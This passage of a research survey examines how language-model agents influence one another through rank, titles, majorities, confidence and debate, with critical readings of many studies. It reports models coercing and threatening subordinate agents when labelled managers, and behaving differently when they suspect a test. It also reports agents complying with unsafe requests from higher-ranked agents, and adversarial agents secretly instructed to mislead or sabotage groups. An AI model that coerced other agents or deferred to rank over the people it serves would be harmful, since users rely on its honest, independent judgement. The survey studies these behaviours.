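| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The higher-ranked agent did better in every comparison, by 1.6 to 6.4 points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 points for unsafe requests. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

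Most of these successes were partial. At turn 5, the persuader fully convinced the other agent in 6.6% to 9.5% of conversations when it ranked higher and in 4.7% to 7.2% when it ranked lower, a gap of about 2 percentage points in every model. Full compliance with unsafe requests ranged from 2.0% to 3.1% when the requester ranked higher and from 1.4% to 2.0% when it ranked lower.

Vijjini and colleagues mark the 6.1-point persuasion gap in Llama 3.1 8B as statistically significant, along with a 3.3-point compliance gap in Mistral 7B from a further comparison of model sizes. But with 1,000 conversations on each side, a gap as large as GPT-5's 2.5 points would appear by chance about one time in seven. The consistent direction across six models is more convincing than any single gap, although the larger, 24-billion-parameter Mistral model complied no more often with a superior.

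### Which agent rank affects

Reversing the ranks changes both agents. A principal may persuade a teacher because the teacher defers, because the principal argues more forcefully, or because teachers are easier for anyone to persuade. When the teacher tries to persuade the principal, the principal may be stubborn, as Choi and colleagues would expect.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, describes the higher-ranked agent as making the same argument as the lower-ranked one, but the two agents shared only the opening two turns. The models wrote the rest in character.

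Conversations between equals would help separate these explanations. If a principal persuades teachers more often than it persuades other principals, the listener's rank matters. If a principal persuades teachers more often than another teacher does, the speaker's rank matters, although the cause could be the title or better arguments. Vijjini and colleagues did generate conversations between two principals and between two teachers, but only to study how agents match each other's language style.

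A higher rank can change how an agent behaves. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes tests in which one model managed another on a task. Calling the two "manager" and "subordinate" instead of peers led to high levels of coercion, including threats against the subordinate, in every model except Anthropic's. These labels also made the models more likely to suspect they were being tested, so it's hard to know how they would behave in real use.

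### Changes over the conversation

Vijjini and colleagues report that rank matters most in the first few exchanges, but their figures show that the gap in success rates between the ranks barely changed from turn 5 to turn 15, since both rates fell a little.

| Model | Persuasion gap, turn 5 | Persuasion gap, turn 15 | Compliance gap, turn 5 | Compliance gap, turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
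| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Rank had nearly its full effect by turn 5, and the effect lasted. Similarly, agreement in Choi and colleagues' study had mostly settled by turn 4. Neither study shows pressure from a superior building up over a long exchange.

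This table is also inconsistent with the main results. It gives Llama 3.1 70B a persuasion gap of more than 5 points at every stage, while the main table gives 1.6. This matters because Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models resist authority better, and Llama is one of their clearest examples. Qwen 2.5 also supports the conclusion, with a gap of 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.8 at 72 billion, but the gaps for the two Mistral models differ by less than a point. GPT-5 has a small gap in both tables, so it was probably less sensitive to rank than the small open models.

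In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Anvesh Rao Vijjini, the study's lead author, attributes the pattern to models copying the human conversations in their training data. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. The researchers compared models trained on example responses with models given further training on people's preferences, and found similar gaps in both. Since both had already learned to follow instructions, the comparison can't show whether the effect existed before that training. Testing a model that has only learned to continue text would be more informative.

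### The judge model

All the persuasion and compliance figures are based on GPT-5's judgments. Three human annotators agreed with GPT-5 in roughly 80% of the conversations they checked, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.64, which is moderate agreement. Agreement fell to 65–68% when they had to distinguish partial from full success, so Vijjini and colleagues merged the two categories. The check covered two of the small models and a Gemma model, but none of the GPT models.

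If the judge makes the same kinds of error whoever is speaking, its errors shrink the gap. The measured gap is then

(1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) × true gap.

A judge that missed a quarter of the persuaded agents and wrongly counted 5% of the others as persuaded would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 7. Errors that depend on rank are more worrying. GPT-5 may classify a teacher's polite "that's a good point" to a principal as persuasion and the same words from the principal as courtesy, which alone could produce a gap of a few points. For unsafe requests, the annotators and the judge disagreed at a higher rate than agents complied, so the small differences there deserve particular caution. Having annotators judge transcripts with the roles removed would help.

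### Why scripted majorities have larger effects

The effect of rank in live conversation, a gap of 2 to 6 points, is about the size of a single title's effect in a script. A single title added only 2 to 5 points to harmful revision in Qu and colleagues' experiment and at most 7 points in Cho and colleagues'. Six unanimous wrong peers added 47 points in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but that figure measures the effect of agreement among the six. The larger effects in Bajaj and Tiganj's study also came from a group, in this case nine experts at once.

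The overall rate of persuasion also differs between the two kinds of study. Newer models can't be the reason, because Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B took part in both. They gave up 96% and 80% of their correct answers when faced with six wrong peers, but a higher-ranked agent in conversation persuaded them only 31% and 27% of the time.

The scripted experiments and the conversations differ in the number of peers, but the difference in task may matter just as much. In the scripted experiments, a model had to pick another letter, usually on a question of fact. In the conversations, it had to give up a stance on something like a school budget after the transcript already showed it objecting. Deutsch and Gerard found that people also yield less once they have committed themselves. A live persuader can also concede a point or look for a compromise, while scripted peers repeat one answer whatever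 the agent thinks.

Live conversation can produce high agreement between agents even without titles. In Choi and colleagues' study, untitled agents agreed on 92% to 99% of text pairs by turn 4 in three of the four comparisons. When a model already agrees with almost any partner, adding a title can increase agreement very little.

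## Group deliberation with confident or expert members

Unlike a pair of agents, a larger group can have a majority, and a member with real or apparent expertise may have several others for or against it. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple group in which one agent makes the decision after five peers each send it an answer and a reason. Some of the peers try to answer correctly. The researchers secretly instructed the others, the adversaries, to argue for the same wrong option.

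The questions came from MMLU-Pro, BBQ (which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes), and MetaTool (which tests whether a model correctly decides when it needs an external tool and which one to use). The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### The number of wrong peers

In the first experiment, all six agents ran on the same model. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over 1,400 questions.

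| Deciding agent | No adversaries | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.6% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.6% | 37.2% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4% | 44.3% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.9% | 53.9% | 39.4% | 19.5% |

Accuracy fell only a little with two adversaries among the five peers, but much faster once there were three. Ko and colleagues compare this with Asch's experiments. The deciding agents still did much better than a majority vote would have. All the adversaries backed the same option, so with three of them a majority vote would have been wrong on every question. GPT-4o got 49% right, four fifths of its accuracy with no adversaries.

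The prompts also encouraged agents to follow the group. They instructed the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and one version described its task as synthesising their collective input. An agent that went along with four or five unanimous peers was therefore partly following its instructions.

The BBQ results are harder to excuse because half of the questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so the deciding agent could check for itself. On the passages about race, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% with no adversaries to 79% with three and 52% with five. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did better when GPT-4o supplied the adversaries, at 99%, 88% and 72%. In the other half of BBQ, the passage doesn't settle the question, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. There o4-mini fell from 99% to 67% and then 28%,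 no better overall than GPT-4o's 99%, 88% and 24%.

### More capable peers, longer arguments and claimed experience

The second experiment changed the model behind the adversaries. The deciding agent saw only numbered responses, without titles or model names, so any impression of expertise had to come from the quality of the message. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy against three adversaries.

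| Adversaries' model | Qwen2.5 7B decides, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B decides, BBQ | Qwen2.5 14B decides, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 14B decides, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.9% | 75.0% | 37.4% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.6% | 69.7% | 31.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 70.9% | 35.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 67.0% | 35.1% | 72.4% |

The larger Qwen model was a more effective adversary than the smaller one in every column. Capability alone can't explain the results, though, because GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, did less damage than Qwen2.5 14B in three of the four columns. Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments from their own family more persuasive. A larger model may also be better at sticking to the wrong option it has to defend, which would make it a more effective adversary even if it gave no impression of expertise. *Directional Influence and Consensus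 Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similarly loose pattern in live exchanges, where smaller models mostly defer to larger ones but no fixed hierarchy emerges.

In the third experiment a single adversary lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. This caused a large drop in accuracy only for Qwen2.5 14B on BBQ passages that contained the answer, from 81% to 72% for questions about gender and from 91% to 81% for questions about race. In all other cases the loss was 4 points or less.

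Ko and colleagues conclude that one verbose peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries. This roughly holds for Qwen2.5 7B on BBQ. For Qwen2.5 14B, adding a second adversary with a one-sentence argument lowered the score by 16 to 18 points on the passages that contained the answer, compared with about 10 points for the longer argument. A three-paragraph argument can also contain more reasons than a single sentence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

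The last experiment most resembles the earlier tests of titles. The researchers told three adversaries to present themselves as trustworthy experts and stress their experience and authority. This did not lower Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy any further, and raised it slightly on some BBQ questions. Qwen2.5 14B lost accuracy in every MMLU-Pro category and up to 7 points on BBQ passages that did not settle the question. When the passage contained the answer, these claims had no effect.

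This comparison probably understates the effect of claiming experience, because three of the five prompts used for the supposedly neutral adversaries already asked for an authoritative tone or allowed fake authority.

### Teams that fall short of their best member

In these experiments the apparent experts were wrong by design. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams make good use of a member that actually knows more. Teams of four agents with no assigned roles discussed a problem for four rounds. A randomly chosen member then reported what it took to be the team's consensus.

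The first tasks came from research on human teams. In one, a team that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by usefulness. Its error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. The researchers gave one agent NASA's reasoning and compared the team's error with that agent's error when it worked alone. For teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the team's error was 79% higher than the expert's when nobody had identified the expert, and 82% higher when the prompt named the expert and urged the others to rely on it.

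A similar exercise about a yacht fire gave 56% and 59%. Naming the expert seemed to help only in a task about electing a student president. The excess error there fell from 99% to 74%, but that drop is close to the margin of error. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with older studies in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The second set of tasks used stronger and more varied models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard academic questions, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems.

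| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right alone | Shortfall with expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 50.0% | 54.0% | 61.5% | 12% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 7% |
| HLE | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 67.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. The paper's abstract gives losses of "up to 37.6%" for teams that knew who the expert was, but the paper's range of 8.1% to 37.6% is for teams that didn't know. Naming the expert closed between a third and just over half of the gap. Identifying the expert was therefore a large part of the problem on these benchmarks, but it hardly mattered on the ranking tasks.

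The comparison is also tougher than "best member" suggests. The expert changes from question to question, and the fourth column counts a question as solvable if any of the four agents got it right alone, even by luck. Four agents guessing at random on GPQA's four-option questions would produce at least one right answer 68% of the time. The researchers named an agent that had answered correctly whenever there was one, so a team that always followed the named expert would still have matched the fourth column, but the agents had no way to know how reliable the naming was.

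### Compromise as the proposed cause

Pappu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to compromise. In one Moon discussion the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the spacesuits already controlled temperature. A non-expert replied that both sides had valid points and proposed eighth place.

To measure how common this was, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the messages in 30 transcripts per task, all from teams that knew who the expert was. In the Moon task, shortfalls were larger in teams that compromised more (correlation 0.55) and in teams whose experts conceded more (0.58), and smaller in teams whose non-experts deferred more (−0.44). The election task showed the same pattern, but the correlations for the yacht task were not significant.

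The experiment's design partly explains these correlations. The expert's ranking was close to the official one, so a team that settled on a midpoint was bound to score worse. The protocol also encouraged compromise by asking the last speaker for a consensus, and three times out of four that speaker was not the expert. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because their training rewards agreeableness, but they did not test models without that training.

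Two further results fit the idea that the group dilutes each member's contribution. Teams of four fell further short of their expert than pairs did, and teams of eight fell further short still. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result hardly changed.

### Following false experts while underusing real ones

Agents that give all apparent experts about the same weight can trust false experts too much and real ones too little. For example, an agent might be 75% sure of A on a two-option question and assume that anyone who seems expert is right 70% of the time.

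- One real expert, right 95% of the time, says B. By Bayes' rule the agent's belief in A should fall to 14%, and it should switch. With its fixed weight, belief falls only to 56%, and the agent keeps A.
- Three false experts, who do no better than chance, all say B. Belief in A should stay at 75%. With the fixed weight it falls to 19%, and the agent switches to B.

The two studies resemble these two cases. The false experts that did the most harm to the deciding agent had the majority on their side, whereas the real expert in a team of four faced three non-experts. In the earlier experiment with stated accuracies, the models similarly responded to differences in reliability in the right direction but too weakly.

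The form of the answer also affects how far agents defer. When a team has to produce a ranking, it can compromise by settling midway between the expert's view and another. Multiple-choice questions don't allow this, so an agent that gives a peer slightly too much weight may end up adopting its answer completely.

A team's decision also depends on whether its expert holds its position. The idea that titled agents do so came up in the two-agent conversations but wasn't properly tested, and some of the Moon experts clearly didn't. Batra and colleagues found that professional status was a weaker signal than a track record in the small models they tested, and the same may be true of being named as the expert.

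### Confidence during live debate

An agent in a live debate can also signal expertise by sounding sure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded how stated confidence changed in 7,300 runs by groups of three, five or seven agents. The agents used open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most tasks, they answered alone, then saw each other's answers, reasons and confidence ratings, and could revise their own answers for up to four more rounds.

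| Outcome | Rise in confidence, first to last round | Confidence in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group ended right | 5.54 points | 93.10 |
| Group ended wrong | 10.49 points | 89.34 |

Groups that ended wrong gained more confidence during debate than groups that ended right, but much of the difference may come from their lower starting confidence. Subtracting the rise from the final figure gives a starting confidence of about 79 for the groups that ended wrong and 88 for those that ended right. Both then closed about half of the gap to 100.

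The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong groups shrank from about 9 points before the debate to 4 afterwards, so confidence, already a poor guide to the truth, became a worse one. Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, by an average of 10.56 points in groups that ended right and 7.42 in groups that ended wrong.

The first-round majority usually prevailed in these debates, about nine times out of ten when it was correct and about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong. Pitre and colleagues also counted the debates in which a minority started with the right answer.

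| Agents in the group | Correct minority, group ended right | Correct minority, group ended wrong | Share that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% of debates | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% of debates | 14.7% of debates | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% of debates | 17.7% of debates | 12% |

The larger groups included additional models, so size may not explain the whole decline. The decline is still consistent with the finding that bigger teams lose more of what their expert knows. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven also did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate.

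### Debates between two confident models

In *CRAwDAD*, first released in 2025, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had only two models debate, so neither faced a majority. The models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect, such as whether a student's test score would have been lower without coffee. One model answered first and rated its confidence. If the other disagreed, they argued for up to two more turns.

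Both models changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert note that the models may have been responding to the confidence rating or to better arguments, since a model may be most confident when its arguments are strongest. Unlike a scripted experiment, this one couldn't hold the argument fixed and vary the tone.

The debates still improved the answers. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% when Qwen3 spoke first and from 78.0% to 87.5% when DeepSeek-R1 did. On 577 of the roughly 1,900 questions the first speaker got wrong, it rated its confidence above 90% and then accepted a correction or lost the argument.

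High confidence was not very informative in this study because the prompt told the first speaker to be confident, and ratings never fell below 60%. If a second opinion had been available only when the first speaker was unsure, accuracy would have been 5.7% lower.

Several things may have made these debates more productive than the larger ones. The two models were trained differently and so made different mistakes. Either model could check an answer by working through a formula. And a model that was wrong had only one opponent, with no other model supporting its answer.

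### The Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change

A mathematical model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 gives a more exact way to describe who influences whom. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted it to discussions between language-model agents. In each round an agent's new belief is a weighted average of three things: what it believed at the very start, what it believes now and what its peers believe now. For agent *i*,

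*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*).

- *b*ᵢ(*t*) is the agent's belief in round *t*, such as the probability it gives to option A, and *s*ᵢ is its belief before any discussion.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight that always stays on its starting belief.
- αᵢ determines how the rest of the weight divides between its own current belief and its peers' beliefs.
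- *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention to peers that goes to agent *j*, and these shares add up to 1.

Suppose agent 1 starts out 90% sure of A and agent 2 only 20% sure. Agent 1 has a stubbornness of 0.5 and agent 2 of 0.2, and α is 0.5 for both. Agent 1 therefore puts half its weight on its starting belief and a quarter each on its current belief and its peer's. Agent 2's weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. After one round, agent 1's belief in A is

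0.5 × 90% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%,

and agent 2's is

0.2 × 20% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 90% = 48%.

| Round | Agent 1's belief in A | Agent 2's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 48% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 52.2% |
| Eventually | 80% | 60% |

Agent 2 ends up favouring A, and the average belief settles at 70%. This equals 5/7 of agent 1's starting belief plus 2/7 of agent 2's, so the stubborn agent had two and a half times as much influence, regardless of whether A is true.

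### Which agents gain influence

Bause and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models. They estimated the influence weights separately for each question and found that a few agents usually dominated, though not always the same ones. Stubborn agents had the most influence, as did agents that were confident at the start, especially relative to the next most confident member. Confidence here means how strongly an agent's own probabilities favoured one answer. Agents never reported this confidence to each other. Giving an agent a different role, such as doctor or careless student, also changed its influence.

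More competent agents, those that gave the right answer a higher probability, also tended to have more influence. In one example, the most confident agent persuaded a group that was mostly wrong to adopt the right answer.

A classifier that used the agents' starting beliefs predicted with 90% accuracy whether a given agent would become the most influential, but with five agents, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. The model fits the discussions closely, but with five agents it has 25 adjustable parameters for each question, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The link between stubbornness and influence also follows partly from the model's arithmetic, as the two-agent example shows. The real agents usually reached full consensus, which the formula produces only in special cases, such as when agents have little or no stubbornness.

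The paper also works out when a discussion should beat the best single agent. A group gains accuracy because different agents may be best on different questions and because averaging cancels some of their errors, but it loses accuracy when the wrong agent has influence. The group does better than the best agent if the two gains together exceed that loss. The loss is small if confident agents are usually right, but if they are confidently wrong, a fixed average of everyone's first answer can do better than a discussion.

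A few agents dominated here, which can be consistent with the result for the teams that compromised. In those teams, one agent had better information but was not necessarily more stubborn. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an expert that gives ground loses influence however much it knows.

### How many independent opinions remain

When every agent in a group gives the same answer after a debate, a user may take this as several opinions in agreement. Batra and colleagues measured how many it is really worth. Three copies of one model debated each question, and in a control condition the same three agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. If ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right, the number of effective independent voters is

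*n*_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

This is the earlier formula for correlated answers with *N* = 3. It gives 3 when the agents err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together.

On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, groups that debated for twelve rounds ended with 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in control groups with no exchange. Debate raised the formula's correlation to between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 in the control groups. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the control groups.

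Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Suppose each of three agents is right 70% of the time on questions with two options. If all three independently choose the same answer, it is 93% likely to be right. If they always give the same answer, as when two copy the third, it is 70% likely to be right.

Shorter debates of three rounds already showed the cost. The table gives percentage-point changes on questions with a known answer.

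| Model | Accuracy, debate against a vote on first answers | Unanimous wrong answers, debate against no exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 (not significant) | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

The columns are compatible because debate can make wrong answers unanimous without making them more frequent. When two agents were wrong and the third was right, the majority answer was already wrong before the debate, and often the only change was that the third agent adopted it. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

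Three agents that all find the right answer through discussion are perfectly correlated, so a low number of effective voters is not a failure in itself. But disagreement is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, and debate removes much of that disagreement while raising accuracy by about one point. A system can keep the warning by recording each agent's answer before discussion starts.

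## Simulated courts, review committees and audits

Courts, review committees and audit firms rely on one person to turn other people's work into a decision. In a multi-agent system, a senior agent may do this job using reports from subordinate agents. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether senior agents use such reports as their role requires. The study gives the title to the agent receiving the reports, whereas most experiments on titles give it to the peer. Any deference would therefore be by a senior agent to its subordinates.

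The study covered eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), two of GLM-5.3 (standard and Flash), Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The models worked through 12,392 episodes, each a single run of one case. The researchers prepared the subordinates' documents in advance, so a senior agent could search and read them but couldn't question whoever wrote them.

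### Three duties and three failure rates

Each simulated institution tests a different duty.

- In peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, which a program chair then makes. *Majority following* is the share of program chairs' decisions that side with a majority of vague reviews against ICLR's actual decision.
- In the US Supreme Court, a judge must check the lawyers' claims against the record. *Error adoption* is the share of rulings that repeat as true a false fact that the researchers planted in one side's argument.
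- In a UK parliamentary inquiry, a committee chair must report the evidence along with the limits that witnesses placed on it. *Limitation loss* is the share of cited claims that appear without either of their two stated limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period.

### One paper from review to decision

One case uses a paper that ICLR rejected. Claude Sonnet 5 read the paper and wrote four reviews. Three recommend acceptance, with scores of 7, 7 and 8, in terms general enough to fit many papers. The fourth recommends rejection and cites specific content. The case folder contains the paper, these reviews, the authors' real rebuttal and the reviewers' replies, in which no reviewer changes their score.

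The area chair's one-sentence role prompt identifies the model as the area chair for a submission at a top machine-learning venue. The agent reads the files, writes a summary and recommends acceptance or rejection. A program chair then reads the summary and the same files and decides whether to accept the paper. If the program chair accepts it, the case counts as majority following.

The control version keeps the same paper and rebuttal, but three specific reviews argue for rejection and one vague review argues for acceptance. Xie and colleagues did this for 118 papers. ICLR had accepted 58 of them, and for those the vague majority argued for rejection.

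When the prompt included only a title, program chairs sided with the majority 99% of the time if its reviews were specific and 48% of the time if they were vague. Vague reviews got a rejected paper accepted about as often (46%) as they got an accepted paper rejected (50%).

The program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of the 944 cases with a vague majority. This may be deference, but both chairs read the same files and could have reached the same view separately. The study can't rule this out because no program chair decided before seeing the recommendation.

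### Results by institution and model

Each model worked under two prompts. One gave the title and the task, and the other added a list of five to seven duties.

| Model | Majority following: title only | Majority following: duties listed | Error adoption: title only | Error adoption: duties listed | Limitation loss: title only | Limitation loss: duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
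| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 1% | 0% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 3% | 0% | 45% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 5% | 6% | 57% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 7% | 7% | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 4% | 4% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 2% | 3% | 48% | 29% |
| All eight | 48% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 47% | 33% |

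The planted errors rarely appeared in a ruling, but the task made them easy to avoid. About 90% of the errors concerned the lower court's decision or the case's procedural position. The judge had the correct record, and its instructions required it to state what the lower court had held. The models may also have memorized the cases, because they are real and public.

The figures for limitation loss depend heavily on who scores the reports. Three human annotators checked a sample in which the scoring model had found a loss rate of 47%, and their individual rates ranged from 14% to 85%. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates. The figures also exclude claims that the chair never mentioned. With only a title in the prompt, chairs cited fewer than half of the claims.

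General ability did not reliably predict performance. GLM-5.3 ranked third among the eight models on a broad capability index but followed vague majorities more than any of the others.

### When following the majority is reasonable

A program chair may side with a vague majority because it already agrees with that majority. To allow for this, the researchers also had the models judge the papers without reviews. The models still disagreed with ICLR 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only 17 of the 48 percentage points. The reviews added nothing to Opus 5's rate, 16 points to Sol's and 47 to GLM-5.3's.

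ICLR's decision is also an imperfect standard for judging a paper. In a small pilot, two machine-learning researchers examined the reviews of four papers. Both rated the lone dissenter's individual points accurate more often than those of a majority reviewer. But judging each side's case as a whole, one researcher found the majority better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. Some of what the study counts as failure may therefore be reasonable judgment.

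In a test with 30 papers and four models, the models followed the majority 28% of the time when vague reviews outnumbered specific ones two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews lowered the rate by only 3 percentage points, so the models were responding to the text. With two specific and two vague reviews, the models favored the specific side more than they did when given only the paper. They could recognize the better-supported reviews, but gave them too little weight to offset a larger number of weak ones.

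### What listing the duties changed

The duty list required the area chair to weigh evidence instead of counting votes, and the program chair to overrule a recommendation that merely tallied them. Majority following fell by 20 points overall. However, the chairs' agreement with a specific majority that agreed with ICLR also fell, from 99% to 91%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the majority is right. For Sol, decisions against ICLR fell by 26 points when the majority was vague and rose by 15 points when it was specific. If a share *p* of majorities agree with ICLR, and those are the specific ones, listing the duties changes Sol's agreement with ICLR by

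26(1 − *p*) − 15*p* percentage points,

which is a gain only if *p* is below about 63%. For all eight models together, the threshold is about 71%. In a separate set of 119 papers with real three-to-one votes, the majority agreed with ICLR 78% of the time, which would make the duty list slightly harmful by this measure. The calculation is rough because real reviews don't divide so neatly into vague and specific ones. On those 119 papers, the models' agreement with ICLR stayed between 76% and 78% whichever prompt they had.

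Models varied widely around this average. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5 followed vague majorities far less often and agreed with specific majorities no less often than before. Opus 5 had little room to improve. Its agreement with specific majorities fell 6 points, and it barely improved on vague ones.

In the simulated court, listing the duties in the prompt didn't change how often rulings adopted the false statement, but it raised the share that named the statement and rejected it from 9% to 25%. For Opus 5, that share rose from 53% to 84%, while Luna and Qwen3.5 didn't improve. In the parliamentary reports, 723 claims appeared both with and without the list in the prompt. Adding the list restored limitations to 139 of these claims and removed limitations from 51.

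The duty list's effect also depended on the software around the model. On 20 hard cases per institution, the list raised DeepSeek's average success rate by 26 points in DeepSeek's own agent software and by 2 points in the main experiment's software.

The study had no condition without a title, so its results don't isolate the effect of one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a looser test, in which groups of Claude agents built a computer game. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference, and the games were poor either way.

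### Challenges to an auditor's estimate

Xie and colleagues put the agent in charge. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (October 2026), Wang made it a senior associate on an audit team, below the partner who leads the audit. Wang studied whose disagreement changes the agent's figure when nobody offers new evidence.

The agent estimated a balance in a fictional manufacturer's accounts. One case concerned the allowance for doubtful accounts, the sum a company sets aside to cover customers who may not pay. Management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The agent read management's explanation, with supporting documents in half of the trials, and gave its own estimate. It then learned that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low and wanted it to reconsider.

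The challenger was the engagement partner, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). All four were people described in the prompt, not other agents. Wang tested eight models in 12 settings, running some models both with and without reasoning.

The table shows the average change in the estimate after each kind of challenge, on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the midpoint of the audit team's range. One point equals $11,000 in the example above. In each cell, the first number is the change after a "too high" challenge, which pushes towards management's figure, and the second is the change after a "too low" challenge.

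| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
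| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | −56 / −8 | −42 / −30 | −75 / −4 | −17 / −20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | −41 / +33 | −30 / +25 | −49 / +41 | −6 / +9 |

GPT-6 Sol, shown here at low reasoning effort, behaved similarly in its two other settings. The results for both Qwen settings need caution because Qwen changed at least 40% of its estimates after a neutral request to confirm them.

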